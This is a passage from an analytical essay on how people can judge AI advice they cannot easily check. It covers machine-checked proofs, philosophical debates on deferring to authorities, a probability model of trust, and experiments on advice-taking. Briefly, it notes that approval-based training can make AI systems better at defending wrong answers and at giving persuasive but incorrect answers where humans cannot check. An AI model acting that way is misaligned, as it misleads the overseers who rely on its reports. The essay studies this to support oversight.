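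Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a five-year project to formalise the same theorem, checked the result himself. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also looked for cheating. He had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, inspected the roughly 100 it found, and saw that they only defined a convenience. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, and he wrote that the formal version "adds nothing" to the mathematics. He thought it was important because it meant that formalising new research as it appears had become realistic.

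The classification of finite simple groups was a harder test because hardly anyone could claim to have checked the original proof, which about 100 mathematicians wrote across more than 500 articles. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

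The machine check was stricter than decades of human scrutiny had been. Most of the errors found in the published work were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but 34 were serious enough for Axiom to call them noteworthy. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but the published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes proving it another way.

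Mathematicians had a real novel insight to judge when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and he released it as 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge also had prose versions, but they ran to more than 250,000 pages.

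The next day the people who maintain Lean and its library declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had examined carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
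- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted the exported proof, a plain file that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that an independent checker found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on.

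On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University happened to post a readable 940-page proof of the same conjecture, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. According to Torres, within about eight hours several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. Mathematicians accepted the other proof within a day, although nobody had read it through.

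The mathematicians who checked the Riemann proof scrutinised the proof itself by running a test, rather than deferring to Alpöge or Claude. Most other people are deferring to the dozens of people who ran the checkers. But those people had no part in the proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat their work.

### Whether the statement means what people intended

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), for example, Buzzard writes a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

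That slip would do little damage, because nobody could prove the false statement and the failure would reveal the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, since its proof will pass every check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Buzzard found around 38 cases in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the full result, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

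A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it accompanies. Torres summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem may then be correct even though the explanation people read is wrong.

A statement takes less work to check when experts have already examined the definitions it uses. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because it was already in Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions the statement depends on are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the successful proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

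His reasoning is partly sound. If a faulty definition had left a real simple group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and the agents could not have proved it. A definition that let too much onto the list would be harder to detect this way. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has formalised, similarly warns that people still need to check whether its formal statements match the originals.

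Software raises the same difficulty in a more practical form. Engineers can prove properties of a program much as mathematicians prove theorems, but the work has traditionally been slow. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

Suppose an AI system proves that a software library cannot crash with a memory error, but the proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. An engineer who wants to use the library in a larger program has to decide whether her program meets those conditions. She also needs more than the absence of memory errors, because a program that never crashes can still calculate the wrong answer or send private data to the wrong person.

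Most things that people want from advice have no formal definition. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but a doctor and her patient may disagree about what counts as a good outcome. If they had a proof that a treatment plan met some formal standard, they would still have to decide whether it was the right standard.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

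After the checks on the Riemann proof, mathematicians were certain of the result but mostly unable to explain it. Rubinstein used several AI models to draft a readable account. On 22 November the draft was 265 pages long and reduced the hypothesis to 13 other claims, none of which it proved outright. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought distilling its ideas would take years.

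Formal checking can make that work easier. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that six checkers accepted it. Because the statements stayed the same and a computer could recheck the result, the team could shorten the proof this much without worrying that they had broken the argument unnoticed.

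How much the missing explanation matters depends on what the overseer wants to do next. Someone who only needs to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, for instance to remove an assumption from another theorem, can use the result at once, but someone who wants to apply the method to a different problem needs to know how it works. Anthropic holds that a formal proof should not replace an explanation that people can understand. A field that accumulated only formal proofs without explanations would gradually lose the people able to judge whether new statements were worth proving.

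Seven specialists make a related case for patience in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They welcome AI's part in formalisation but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They argue that doing this badly would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

### Checking as the bottleneck

Even when checking an answer is far easier than finding it, AI systems can produce more answers than people have the capacity to check. This is already happening with Mathlib. None of Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat can enter the library as they stand, because its maintainers do not currently accept AI reviews and are reluctant to spend time reviewing AI-written code, most of which is poor. The Next Web counted around 3,000 open proposals for changes to the library, more than 600 of them active in the review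 queue. The kernel can confirm that a proof is valid, but the maintainers also want definitions that other people can use and build on.

Other sciences may face a harder version of the same problem. If AI systems propose hypotheses faster than researchers can test them, testing becomes the bottleneck. Outside mathematics and software, testing often means growing cells, recruiting patients or waiting for a material to wear out. Other AI systems can help people read and criticise the results, but the experiments still take time.

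## Whether to believe a better-informed source that seems wrong

Overseers sometimes have to act before anyone can check an answer. Health officials whose AI system recommends earlier cancer screening, for example, cannot avoid deciding by waiting for results, because keeping the current rules is also a decision. If the system has been right more often than the officials on questions whose answers are now known, but this advice looks wrong to them, they have to decide how much weight to give their doubts.

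### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem with human experts in mind. An *epistemic authority* is a source that is much better placed than somebody else to find the truth about a subject. In a 2012 book, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that a person who recognises such an authority should treat its belief as a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" (quoted in Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*). On this view, known as *preemption*, the person remembers her other reasons but stops using them. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may know that she is late, but she does not weigh that against the law.

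On the *total-evidence view*, an authority's verdict is one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very strong one, and people should weigh it with everything else they know. Take the doctor who suspects a strained muscle when her diagnostic system reports a blood clot. If she accepts the system as an authority on clots, then under preemption, she should stop considering that the pain gets worse when the patient twists. On the total-evidence view, that symptom is still evidence against a clot, though it may be weak.

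The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a person makes up her own mind first, then gives extra weight to the authority's answer wherever the two differ. When this changes her mind, she is wrong only as often as the authority, but when she keeps her own answer, she is wrong as often as she was before. She can match the authority's overall record only by following it every time.

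Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject must predict each flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes.

Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that Raz's argument, even if sound, only supports following the authority every time. A person could do that without discarding her own reasons, if she treated the authority's word as strong enough to outweigh them. Lackey also thinks a person would do better to make exceptions, either when she knows the authority is wrong or when its claim is highly doubtful.

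Lackey is right that it would help to know when to make an exception, but a person cannot always tell whether she knows something or only feels sure of it. Making an exception for highly doubtful claims is riskier, because it would have ruled out Move 37. Raz explicitly assumes that the person has no other relevant information, which amounts to assuming that she cannot tell the authority's errors from its insights. Most overseers can tell them apart a little, but the doctor in the earlier calculation gained almost nothing even when she used her veto as well as she could. For an overseer like her, Raz's advice is very nearly right, though his argument does not prove it.

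### Lackey's objection from outrageous claims

Lackey's best-known objection concerns authorities who assert something obviously false. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, it is rational for her to believe him, despite her massive evidence against the claim.

Zagzebski anticipated this kind of case and imagines a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski assumes that the patient is more certain that she should not take so many pills than that the physician is a good guide to her health. The patient can therefore stop treating the physician as an authority, and preemption no longer applies.

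Lackey answers that the patient has then compared the physician's claim with what she already knew, which amounts to weighing evidence. She adds that many people never withdraw their trust. In a closed community, the members' other beliefs come from the same leaders, so a terrible teaching may not seem odd to anyone. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other. Someone who stops trusting an authority after years of deferring to it may have hardly any evidence of her own.

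Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers rather than authorities. Jurors, for example, hear expert witnesses from both sides and reach their own verdict on all the evidence. People can judge an adviser partly by how clearly she explains things and how well she answers questions, even when they cannot tell who is right.

Judging a source by the quality of its explanations works less well for AI systems than for human witnesses, because training on human approval can make a system better at defending wrong answers, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. An overseer who chose between AI systems this way might choose the one best at defending its mistakes.

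### Grundmann's defence of preemption

In *Preemptive Authority* (2021), Thomas Grundmann defends preemption and accepts a consequence that Zagzebski tried to avoid. He argues that when an expert's claim seems outrageous, that alone gives a layperson no reason to reject it.

Grundmann calls a judgement outrageous for a person at a given time if she then has "the strong impression" that it is false. She need not be confident that it is false, and may even know that her impression is misleading. Grundmann describes a logic student who sees an argument as clearly invalid, hears from his instructor that it is valid, and rightly accepts her verdict, although the argument still looks invalid to him. Disagreement alone does not make a judgement outrageous, because two people whose sums differ slightly do not find each other's answers absurd. A large difference is not necessary either, since "2 +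 2 = 5" is only out by one.

His argument for preemption has two premises:

1. If a layperson adds her own evidence about the subject to the expert's judgement, her conclusion will differ at least slightly from the expert's.
2. When her conclusion differs for this reason, it is most likely irrational.

A layperson who adjusts an expert's view using her own evidence will most likely reach an irrational conclusion. Suppose an expert is 90% sure of something, and a layperson adds her doubts and ends up 80% sure. The expert has probably already considered the reasons for those doubts, in which case the layperson is counting them twice. Or the expert may know that those reasons are irrelevant, or the layperson may have weighed them badly.

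Grundmann makes clear that the second premise holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different answers. If the doctor knows that her patient spent yesterday moving furniture and the diagnostic system does not, preemption does not apply to that fact.

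Grundmann thinks that laypeople normally meet these conditions, but Jäger doubts that they can assume an expert has considered their reasons. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński had no way to know whether the instructor had considered the reasons for his plan.

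Where the conditions do hold, Grundmann argues, contrary to Zagzebski, that a layperson cannot use her preempted reasons to conclude that the expert is mistaken. Suppose some objects look red to Fred, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red light is shining on them. Their looking red is then no longer evidence of their real colour, and it is not evidence that his colleague is mistaken, however vivid the red is or however often Fred looks. Grundmann thinks the layperson's own reasons similarly have no weight once the expert has spoken.

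### The grounds that remain

Preemption covers only reasons from the expert's field, so a layperson can still reject an expert's claim on other grounds. According to Grundmann, the layperson may have social evidence about what other people think, notice that the claim contradicts itself or another of the expert's claims, or see that it conflicts with a different field. For example, if a weather forecaster predicts that it will rain potatoes, a layperson can object that potatoes grow underground, where a strong wind is unlikely to pick them up.

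In the 4,000-pills case, the patient can use social evidence. If doctors prescribed that many pills, she would have heard about it, so her physician probably holds a minority view. Grundmann admits that this would not help a patient in an isolated community without access to other medical opinions. That patient might rationally have to accept the prescription, although a decision with so much at stake could justify demanding a second opinion first. For the same reason, he accepts that people in an isolated community might rationally believe Lackey's pastor.

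Grundmann takes the restaurant case from the philosopher David Christensen. Five friends split a bill of €242, and Paul, who works out the shares in his head, announces that each owes €450. If Paul is better at mental arithmetic than his friends, they are not entitled to use their own calculations against him. But they can point out that a share cannot be larger than the whole bill, which is a matter of logic and a claim that Paul presumably accepts too. Grundmann goes through eight outrageous judgements in this way and finds grounds to reject six.

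He does not want grounds for rejecting all outrageous claims, because some are true. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door with no car behind it and lets her switch. About 85% of people stay with their first choice, though switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. Similarly, if somebody adds 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator and lifts it evenly all the way round, it will hang 1.9 metres above the ground, though most people expect the gap to be close to zero.

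Grundmann suggests that the feeling that a claim is absurd may be a decent guide in everyday life but biases people against experts. Experts' claims are especially likely to clash with laypeople's beliefs because experts make discoveries. If so, the better an AI system is at finding novel insights, the more often its correct advice will look absurd to its overseer.

Social evidence is the weakest of Grundmann's grounds when a claim is new. He points out that if 1,000 laypeople, each right slightly more than half the time, independently reach the same answer, they outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. But the professionals who thought Move 37 was a mistake had all learned the same conventions, so their opinions were far from independent. Almost any novel insight will have the majority against it at first. A contradiction is better evidence of error because it does not depend on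 what anyone believed before. If a system recommends a blood thinner and also lists it among the drugs the patient must avoid, the doctor can object without being skilled at diagnosing clots.

Grundmann's defence also assumes that the layperson has strong reason to regard the source as an expert. He concedes in a footnote that when the evidence of expertise is weak, preemption is only partial and people may sometimes reject a claim simply because it is outrageous. Overseers of AI systems are often in this position. They may know that a system is excellent in general but not whether it is good at the question in front of them, so how absurd its advice seems can still matter.

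### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to AI systems that are more reliable than human experts in some field. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that such systems are not experts, because expertise requires understanding, and that the expertise belongs to the person and the system together. This may affect who deserves credit or blame, but it matters less for what to believe, since sailors are right to believe a barometer's readings even though it understands nothing about the weather.

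Lange thinks AI strengthens the usual objections to preemption. People may assume that a very accurate system has already considered their reasons when it has not. AI systems can also influence what people see and read, which makes it harder to notice that a trusted system is misleading them. The systems also show no hesitation or self-doubt that could warn people of a mistake. Finally, a person who sets aside her own reasons to accept an unexplained verdict has no other reasons to replace them. This last objection applies better to image classifiers than to today's language models, which do give reasons, though those reasons may not indicate whether the answer is right.

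Lange therefore prefers a total-evidence view, which he turns into a rule. The user should defer to a recognised AI authority unless at least one of four conditions holds:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
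- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice, Lange's rule is close to Grundmann's position. Under both, people should defer by default, with an exception for when they have evidence the source lacks, and neither includes "it seems obviously wrong" as a reason to hold back. A user who followed Lange's rule strictly would accept a shocking recommendation as readily as a routine one if none of the four conditions held.

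The rule gives sensible answers about the doctor and the clot. If hospitals have tested the system on patients like hers and it has no history of overdiagnosing clots, she should defer unless a comparable source disagrees or she knows something it does not. Lange suggests that users with extra information can give it to the system and ask for a new assessment. If the system still reports a clot after the doctor enters the fact about the furniture, she can no longer object that it was missing that fact.

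The conditions are less helpful when a conclusion is truly new. People validate a system on questions with known answers, so a conclusion unlike anything in the test set may count as a domain mismatch simply because it is new. The health officials might have tested their system on predicting the results of finished trials, while its advice concerns an age group that no trial has studied. If they interpret "domain" strictly, they would withhold deference from exactly the advice they could not have reached themselves. They could accept the advice if they took the domain to be cancer screening in general, but they would then have little protection if the system is guessing about younger patients.

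The condition about conflicting authorities has the opposite weakness. If the system is clearly more reliable than human experts, no human's disagreement can trigger the condition and block an insight. That is the right result for Move 37, but it means the overseer must consult other AI systems, whose agreement may mean little if they share the same errors. Evidence of past errors concerns old cases, and so novel evidence is the most useful condition, because the overseer does not need to judge the conclusion to know that the system never saw a particular fact.

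Lange concludes that few current systems qualify for deference under his rule, though narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing. This standard is reasonable for a product that a hospital is about to buy, but a hospital can apply it only to questions it knows how to test.

### How much a surprising claim should lower trust

Most overseers are unsure about both the claim and the source, and probability theory can handle the two doubts together. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes a simple model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, regardless of the truth. Real sources seldom answer at random, but this is a convenient way to represent a source whose reliability an overseer cannot vouch for.

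Suppose, slightly more realistically, that a reliable source is right 99% of the time. An overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI system is reliable in this sense and a 10% chance that it answers by coin flip. The system then asserts a claim that she had given a 1% chance of being true.

In 100,000 cases like this one, the claim would be true in 1,000 and false in 99,000. Reliable systems would assert it in 891 of the true cases (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.99) and 891 of the false ones (99,000 × 0.9 × 0.01). Coin-flippers would assert it in 50 of the true cases and 4,950 of the false ones. That makes 6,782 assertions, of which 941 are true, so the overseer's belief in the claim should rise from 1% to about 14%. Only 1,782 of the assertions came from reliable systems, so her trust should fall from 90% to about 26%.

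Her trust falls so far because reliable sources rarely assert things that are almost certainly false, while coin-flippers do so half the time. With other starting beliefs, the same calculation gives very different results:

| Belief in the claim before | Belief in the claim after | Trust in the system after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 17% |
| 1% | 14% | 26% |
| 10% | 64% | 66% |
| 30% | 87% | 85% |
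| 50% | 94% | 90% |

The rows differ only in the overseer's starting belief in the claim, which determines both whether she ends up believing it and whether she goes on trusting the system. If her starting belief is above about 6%, she should find the claim more likely true than false after hearing the advice. Few people could say whether an unfamiliar idea deserves a figure of 1% or 6%, and an overseer who is less able than the system has particularly little reason to trust her own figure. If the claims she rates at 1% turn out true 10% of the time, she should give this one a 64% chance of being true after the advice, rather than the 14% that follows from her own figure.

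The last row also represents preemption in this model, where an overseer sets aside all her own reasons. She starts at 50%, so once the system asserts the claim, her confidence in it equals her estimate of the system's accuracy. The assertion doesn't change that estimate.

The model assumes that the system's assertion is fresh evidence, so the overseer's doubts and the assertion each count in full. Grundmann would reject that assumption. If the system has already considered the facts behind the overseer's doubts, she is counting those facts twice, and 14% is too low. If it has overlooked them, the calculation is roughly right. So an overseer needs to find out whether the system has considered the evidence that makes its claim surprising before she decides how much surprise should lower her trust.

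Doubt also carries over to later advice. With her trust at 26%, the overseer should give a probability of only about 63% to the system's next answer on a question where she has no opinion, down from about 94% before the surprise. If the surprising claim was correct, she has missed the insight and will also make less use of good advice on other matters. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that people do lower their trust in a source after an unexpected claim.

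Computer simulations suggest that judging sources by the plausibility of their claims does not work very well. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) summarises earlier simulations in which agents who adjusted their trust this way ended up with beliefs about as accurate as those of agents who never adjusted it, and sometimes slightly less accurate. The adjusting agents did somewhat better when they began with good prior knowledge, though large errors were still common. This fits the table, since adjusting trust helps when the starting belief is sound. An overseer who is outmatched by the system usually lacks a sound starting belief.

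Adjusting trust in a source by how plausible its claims seem may also divide a group. In the simulations in *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024), it made little difference to accuracy but made groups more likely to split, with some agents almost certain that a claim was true and others almost certain that it was false. This happened even though the agents had no loyalties or emotions and were only trying to be accurate. Two overseers of the same AI system could diverge in the same way. If one initially thinks a recommendation is 1% likely to be right and the other thinks it is 30% likely, their trust in the system after hearing it recommend this will be 26% and 85%.

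### What a track record supports

An overseer can avoid relying on her own sense of what is plausible by finding out how often the system has been right. If she later learns that the surprising claim was true, her trust should rise from the original 90% to about 95%, and if she learns that it was false, her trust should fall to about 15%. Either result is more useful than the 26% trust she had when she did not know.

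A *track record* is the system's past accuracy on cases whose answers became known. Manufacturers test a pregnancy kit by comparing its results with what later happens. Hahn and colleagues point out that this method works only for recurring events with observable outcomes. It cannot show whether a particular witness is right about who killed President Kennedy.

Even a short record can be enough to rule out random guessing. If the system answers ten evenly balanced questions correctly, the overseer's trust should rise from 90% to about 99.99%. She then has little reason to doubt that the system is reliable on questions like those ten, but she can still reasonably doubt whether today's question is like them.

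An overseer needs a long record of checked answers to establish that a system's error rate is low. If the system has answered 300 checked cases without a mistake, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would have only about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting them all right. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of faultless cases, so showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single mistake in the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

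This limit applies only to cases of the same kind, and the kind that matters most to the overseer may be rare in the record. Suppose the 300 cases are diagnoses, and the doctor would have got 30% of them wrong on her own. The system then corrected her in 90 cases, which shows only that its error rate when they disagree is below about 3.3%. If just five of the diagnoses struck her as absurd, she has only five correct answers from which to judge absurd-looking advice, and the error rate for such advice could be as high as 45%.

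An overseer who relies on the system's general accuracy needs a very long record before she can believe a claim she gives a 1% chance of being true. Even if she is certain that the system is right 99% of the time, her confidence in the claim should rise only to 50%, because the system's 1% chance of error equals the chance she gave the claim. For her confidence to reach 95%, the system's error rate would have to be about 0.05%, and showing that would take more than 5,600 cases without a mistake.

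Keeping a separate record of claims that seemed absurd to the overseer is much more efficient. If the system has made 59 such claims and all of them proved correct, their error rate is below 5%, again with 95% confidence. She can then believe the next one without first deciding whether its initial probability was 1% or 6%. This also avoids the double counting that worries Grundmann, because the record already reflects how often her doubts were justified.

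### When checkable cases are unlike the others

An overseer who rejects surprising advice will find it hard to learn how often such advice is right. A doctor who sends patients home whenever the system's diagnosis seems absurd to her may never learn which of them had the disease. She will mostly learn the outcomes of cases in which she found the diagnosis plausible, and the system's successes in those cases are weak evidence about the diagnoses she is inclined to reject.

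Training can also make a system better at questions that people can check than at those they cannot. Developers can reward the system for being right when the answers are known, but otherwise they often have to reward answers that people approve of, which may be wrong. A system could therefore have an excellent record on checkable questions while giving merely persuasive answers to the rest.

Even among easy questions, an average can hide large differences. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated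 tries and all the variants.

Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent answers right only about 89% of the time. The scores also do not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because each group started from a question that at least one of five test models had already got wrong. Across the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving a model more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. An overseer who knew only a model's overall average would therefore trust it too much on pictures and too little on text.

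Kelly and colleagues could find this pattern because they knew every answer. They also note that a model can reliably solve one task and still fail a very similar one, so an overseer cannot assume that questions that look alike are of the same kind. The difference between counting mugs and reading a paragraph is obvious once somebody has measured it, but nobody can yet measure how predicting the results of finished cancer trials differs from advising on an age group that no trial has included.

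The officials could get a more relevant track record by testing the system on old screening decisions whose results are now known, giving it only the evidence available at the time. But if the model was trained on the medical literature, its training data may already include those results.

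## How people respond to advice that contradicts them

If an overseer has no record of how the system's surprising advice has turned out, she must rely on her own reaction to it. Psychologists studied such reactions long before modern AI, usually by asking people a question, showing them somebody else's answer and letting them revise their own. People in these experiments mostly give too little weight to the other answer, but in many newer experiments they give too much weight to AI advice, and some of the same people make both mistakes.

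### How far people move towards advice

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked Israeli students for the dates of historical events. The students then saw another person's estimate and gave a final answer, with a small bonus for accuracy. Yaniv measured how far they moved towards the advice, as a share of the gap between the two estimates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

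A person's weight of advice is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. Suppose a student thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and her adviser says 1830. If she settles on 1885, her weight of advice is 20/75, or about 0.27, which was the average among the 30 students in Yaniv's first study. The canal opened in 1869, so she should have moved almost halfway towards her adviser's date.

The advisers were about as accurate as the students, so weights near one half would have been sensible, and in hindsight the best average weight was 0.44. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, shows the same tendency. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality.

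Yaniv's second study, with 48 students, varied the distance between the advice and the student's own estimate. The near, intermediate and far advice was on average 24, 50 and 94 years away. The weights were:

| Students | Near advice | Intermediate advice | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The more knowledgeable students gave advice less weight the further it was from their own answer, while the others showed no clear pattern. In a third study, with 76 students, both groups gave somewhat less weight to more distant advice.

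People can give distant advice less weight and still move further towards it. On these averages, the more knowledgeable students moved about 8 years towards near advice and 16 years towards far advice. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, examined the effect of distance in finer detail in six experiments. In the first, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals. A computer generated the advice by changing each student's own estimate by 5% to 75%, and attributed it to somebody who had ranked 7th out of 100 on the same task.

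The students ignored the advice closest to their own estimates about 80% of the time. Near advice mostly made them more confident in the answer they already had. As the advice got further from their estimates, the weight they gave it rose steeply and then declined slowly, but they kept changing their estimates by larger amounts. This was still true in a later experiment with advice up to 150% away from their estimates.

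### Bias or sensible caution

Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. More knowledgeable people can recall more reasons, so they discount more. Discounting is a mistake if the adviser has equally good reasons that the person cannot see, though it need not come from vanity.

Discounting advice can also be correct. *Context of advice* points out that equal weighting is right only when the advice is exactly as reliable as the person's own estimate. In Yaniv's second study, the more knowledgeable students were wrong by 35 years on average. If a student is off by 35 years and the advice is 94 years from her answer, the advice must be off by at least 59 years, so she is right to give it little weight.

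Giving less weight to advice the further it is from one's own opinion can be rational, even without knowing how good the adviser is. Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is*, show mathematically that this follows if people know their own competence better than the adviser's. A large disagreement is then evidence that the adviser is poor, just as a surprising claim lowered trust in its source in the earlier calculation. But Schultze and colleagues found that weight declined with distance more clearly for the adviser ranked 7th than for one ranked 78th. Uncertainty about the adviser's competence cannot easily explain this, because the students had been told the ranks.

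So the distance effect is probably part bias and part caution, and how much it harms accuracy depends on how good the adviser is. Had Yaniv's first group given all advice 0.17 more weight, their errors would have shrunk by only 3% to 6%, which is not statistically significant. The same habit would harm their accuracy far more if the adviser were much better than they are. An expert who has usually been right to discount distant opinions may therefore be badly prepared for a system that outperforms her.

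In the third study, half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. When the advice was far from their own view, the more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.27 to the helpful advice and 0.18 to the unhelpful. The less knowledgeable students gave slightly more weight to the unhelpful advice (0.34) than to the helpful (0.29). These are small differences in a small study, but they suggest that people who know little may be least able to tell good advice from bad when it surprises them.

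### Recruiters who made a good system worse

People making a numerical estimate can move a third of the way towards advice, but most overseers have to either accept it or reject it outright. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging only their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Dell'Acqua told them roughly how accurate their AI was and let them practise with feedback before the 32 decisions that counted.

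| Recruiters' AI | AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Worse | about 75% | 75.4% |
| Better | about 85% | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% |

Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI makes careful work seem less worthwhile, so people "fall asleep at the wheel". Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the worse AI spent about 10 seconds longer, while those with the better AI spent no extra time. The evidence on effort is fairly strong, but the evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. On the decision to interview, the gap between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance. The difference was borderline significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence.

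Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the gap would replicate. He notes that the descriptions of the two systems differed in more than the percentages. For example, one system was described as performing "very well" and the other "well", so the wording might have caused the gap.

The study is cited as evidence of overreliance, but it also shows plenty of underreliance. Collins points out that the recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation. They scored 74.4%, so they must have overridden at least 11 correct recommendations in every 100 applications. Recruiters with the perfect AI wrongly overrode about 15 in 100, although they had been told that the system was right more than 99% of the time. The more experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI than the others did.

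### Answers in place of "I don't know"

People seem much more willing to accept advice when they have no answer of their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention so that the language model's advice would almost always be wrong.

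In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. When the experiment was repeated with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. A third experiment, with 812 people, also measured accuracy and confidence. Access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

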